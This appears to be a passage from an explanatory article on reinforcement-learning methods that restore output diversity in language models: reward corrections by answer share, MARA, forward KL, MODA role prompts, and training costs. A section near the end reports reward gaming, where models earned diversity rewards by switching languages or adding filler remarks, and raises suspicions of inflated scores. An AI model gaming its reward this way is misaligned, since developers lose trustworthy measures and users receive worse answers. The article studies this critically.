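Sinha, Elango and Liu, in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the narrowing to how often each answer comes up during training. Suppose one good answer makes up 60% of a model's replies, another makes up 20%, and the rest are wrong. Both good answers earn the same reward, but the first comes up three times as often, so it is reinforced three times as much in total and its lead grows. This happens only if some replies earn less reward than others, because training would not reinforce any reply if all earned the same.

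Their correction divides each reward by the answer's share of the group:

corrected reward = reward ÷ share of the group with the same answer

In the driving-test example, each condolence would get a reward of 1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33, and the fourth reply would get 4. In theory, the model learns to give each answer in proportion to its original reward. Two answers with rewards of 9 and 6 would appear 60% and 40% of the time. But an excellent answer with a reward of 10 would appear only 10% of the time if there were also 90 mediocre ones with rewards of 1, so the correction suits tasks where bad answers get no reward.

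The researchers tested it with Gemma 3 4B on puzzles with a known set of valid answers, such as finding every three-dimensional structure that matches a view from above. For the structures, the share of valid answers the model found rose from 32% with ordinary GRPO to 90%. It rose from 10% to 61% for logical expressions and from 16% to 44% for diagrams of cause and effect. The 44% result was the best of 15 combinations of settings, and the others ranged from 18% to 42%.

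This method works only if a program can count how often each answer occurs. If every reply in a group of eight has different wording, each has a share of one eighth and the correction changes nothing. To use it for conversation, a developer would first have to sort the replies by idea, as DARLING's classifier does.

*MaD-RL* (2026) describes a related method for cases where the right proportions are known in advance. In one version, the reward for an answer works out to its target share divided by its current share. If a model should name each US state 2% of the time but names California 50% of the time, the reward for California is 0.04, while the reward for a state it names 1% of the time is 2. This method would suit a request for a random state, but nobody knows the right proportions for replies to someone who has failed a driving test.

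#### Correcting for the reference model

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a repair for the problem that equally rewarded answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model. Their method, MARA, gives the rarer answer a bonus. Setting the two final probabilities equal in their formula shows how large it must be:

bonus = β × ln [ref(common answer) ÷ ref(rare answer)]

If the common answer started out 99 times as likely, the bonus is 0.23 when β is 0.05, and only 0.005 when β is 0.001. A very small change to the reward can therefore undo a large initial imbalance. MARA applies the bonus only to answers that are good enough, and uses a common good answer as the reference point.

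GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased diversity without lowering quality, both for language models and for a model that designs molecules. The clearest demonstration is their experiment with random integers. Their test on chat messages is weaker evidence that MARA can prevent a large loss of diversity, because ordinary training had caused only a small loss in that test.

MARA evens out the probabilities of individual replies, not of the ideas they express. It would aim to make all four driving-test replies equally likely, which would leave condolences at 75%. An idea that can be worded in many ways would remain much more likely than one with few wordings.

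Another proposed fix is to reverse the direction of the KL divergence. Forward KL heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to replies that are likely under the target distribution. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) treats forward KL as the ideal way to cover many solutions, and approximates it by comparing the model with a target distribution over each group of sampled replies. GX-Chen and colleagues warn that just switching the penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning to forward KL may not help. The two positions are compatible, because covering the target produces variety only if the target is varied.

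### Giving the model numbered roles

The methods so far make variety part of the model's normal behaviour. MODA, which *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces, lets the developer switch it on and off. During training, the system prompt tells the model "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on, up to six. Each role answers the same request, and the reward encourages it to differ from the others:

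reward = a × quality + b × gate × distance to the most similar reply − penalties

The weights a and b are fixed numbers. The distance comes from embeddings, and the gate is 1 if a reply passes a quality threshold and 0 otherwise. To set the threshold, the developers score five replies from the original model and start from the lowest score:

threshold = lowest + α × (highest − average)

If the five scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. A reply can therefore earn the diversity reward while scoring well below the original model's average of 5.

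After training, a program can use the roles to get varied replies or leave them out to get one ordinary reply. With roles, the trained version of Qwen3-8B named 40 different shades of blue in 100 attempts, while the original named 18. The table shows changes in average embedding distance and quality for the same model on three other sets of tasks, with and without written reasoning.

| Task | Written reasoning | Diversity | Quality |
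|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench | No | 0.22 → 0.47 | 4.58 → 5.47 |
| NoveltyBench | Yes | 0.26 → 0.80 | 4.90 → 3.39 |
| Research hypotheses | No | 0.14 → 0.55 | 4.03 → 3.80 |
| Research hypotheses | Yes | 0.16 → 0.88 | 3.93 → 3.71 |
| Ideas for future papers | No | 0.16 → 0.18 | 4.25 → 3.96 |
| Ideas for future papers | Yes | 0.14 → 0.19 | 3.79 → 3.68 |

Quality fell in five of the six rows. The paper makes a stronger claim for the open-ended queries from Infinity-Chat, that MODA beats every alternative on both quality and diversity. When the model replied to these without written reasoning, MODA raised diversity from 0.13 to 0.48, compared with 0.27 for DivPO and about 0.2 for DARLING. But "quality" here is accuracy on seven separate tests, such as school maths, which the model took with the roles switched off, so it doesn't measure whether the varied replies were good answers to the queries.

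In one example, the original model was asked for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists, and it chose *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. MODA's six roles gave six different books, including *The Great Gatsby*, but four of the titles contained "night": *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. The repetition suggests a narrow search, and a recent crime novel like *The Night Fire* is a weaker answer to the question than *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

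Role prompts also increase diversity without training. MODA's embedding diversity was 77% higher than that of the original model with the same role prompts. If the same gap holds on Infinity-Chat, where MODA scored 0.48, the original model with role prompts would score about 0.27, twice its score without them and the same as DivPO's.

The developers also ran the older methods themselves, which is a useful check, though a competing team may not have tuned them as carefully. Their DARLING models were more varied than the original Qwen model, but average accuracy on the seven tests fell from 62.9% to 57.9% with one set of training prompts and to 62.7% with another. DivPO raised it to 66.2%. DARLING's combined gain in quality and diversity may therefore depend on the model, the training data and the tests.

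### Can a model game the diversity measure?

A model trained to maximise a measure may raise it in ways nobody wanted. Li and colleagues saw this when they replaced DARLING's classifier with a count of four-word sequences that no other reply contained. On maths problems, the model often earned the diversity reward by switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. Its accuracy fell slightly below that of a model trained for quality only.

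Measures of meaning are harder to game, but they can still be gamed. MODA's reward penalizes replies that are long, are in the wrong language or mention the role number. Without the language penalty, some models mixed languages and their quality dropped. The version rewarded only for diversity was the most varied of all those tested, but its accuracy collapsed when the roles were switched on.

The scores are also somewhat suspicious. With written reasoning, MODA's average distance between replies to the same Infinity-Chat query was 0.91, a similarity of about 0.09. Jiang and colleagues found similarities of 0.1 to 0.2 between replies to *different* queries. They used another embedding model, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but replies this far apart may no longer be answering the same question. Averaged over the four sets of tasks without written reasoning, embedding distance rose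 by 155%, while the diversity score from a separately trained classifier rose by only 13%. The two scales differ, but the larger gain was on the kind of measure that training had rewarded.

DARLING's results have a similar weakness. Its classifier was trained on the same human labels as the NoveltyBench classifier that scored the trained models, so both may make the same mistakes. The NoveltyBench classifier disagreed with people on about a fifth of pairs, so a model could learn to produce differences that the classifier counts but people don't. Li and colleagues report no such gaming. A better test would have people count the ideas and judge separately whether each reply fits the prompt.

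### What does training cost compared with prompting?

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that prompts are cheap, work immediately and can be used by anyone, whereas training is slow, expensive and mostly available to model developers. A single pass through DARLING's 10,000 prompts, with eight replies each, requires generating and scoring 80,000 replies and comparing 280,000 pairs. DivPO's keyword experiment started from 500,000 sampled lists. A developer would also have to repeat the work for each new model.

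Training can still use less compute in the long run. A chatbot that writes five replies to each message and sends one will have written 80,000 unused replies after 20,000 messages. Updating the weights takes more compute than writing replies, so it takes more messages for training to save compute overall, but a popular service would soon handle that many. A one-line request for originality adds almost no compute to a message, so training is preferable to it only if it produces better replies.

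These methods also tend to start late in training. The Olmo models lost most of their diversity during supervised fine-tuning, and DivPO, MODA and the DARLING versions of Llama all started from models that had already been through that stage. DARLING's maths models were an exception, since they started from base models. MODA's developers acknowledge that their method can't go beyond what the starting model can produce. Broader fine-tuning data might preserve more variety, but using it would mean changing an earlier and larger stage of training.

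The tests of DivPO, DARLING and MODA used single prompts, not multi-turn conversations. In a conversation, the quality score would have to account for every earlier message. If a couple have already ruled out flying, a reward model given only the last message might still give a high score to "How about Hawaii?", an unusual and well-written reply. Training on that score would make such irrelevant suggestions more common.
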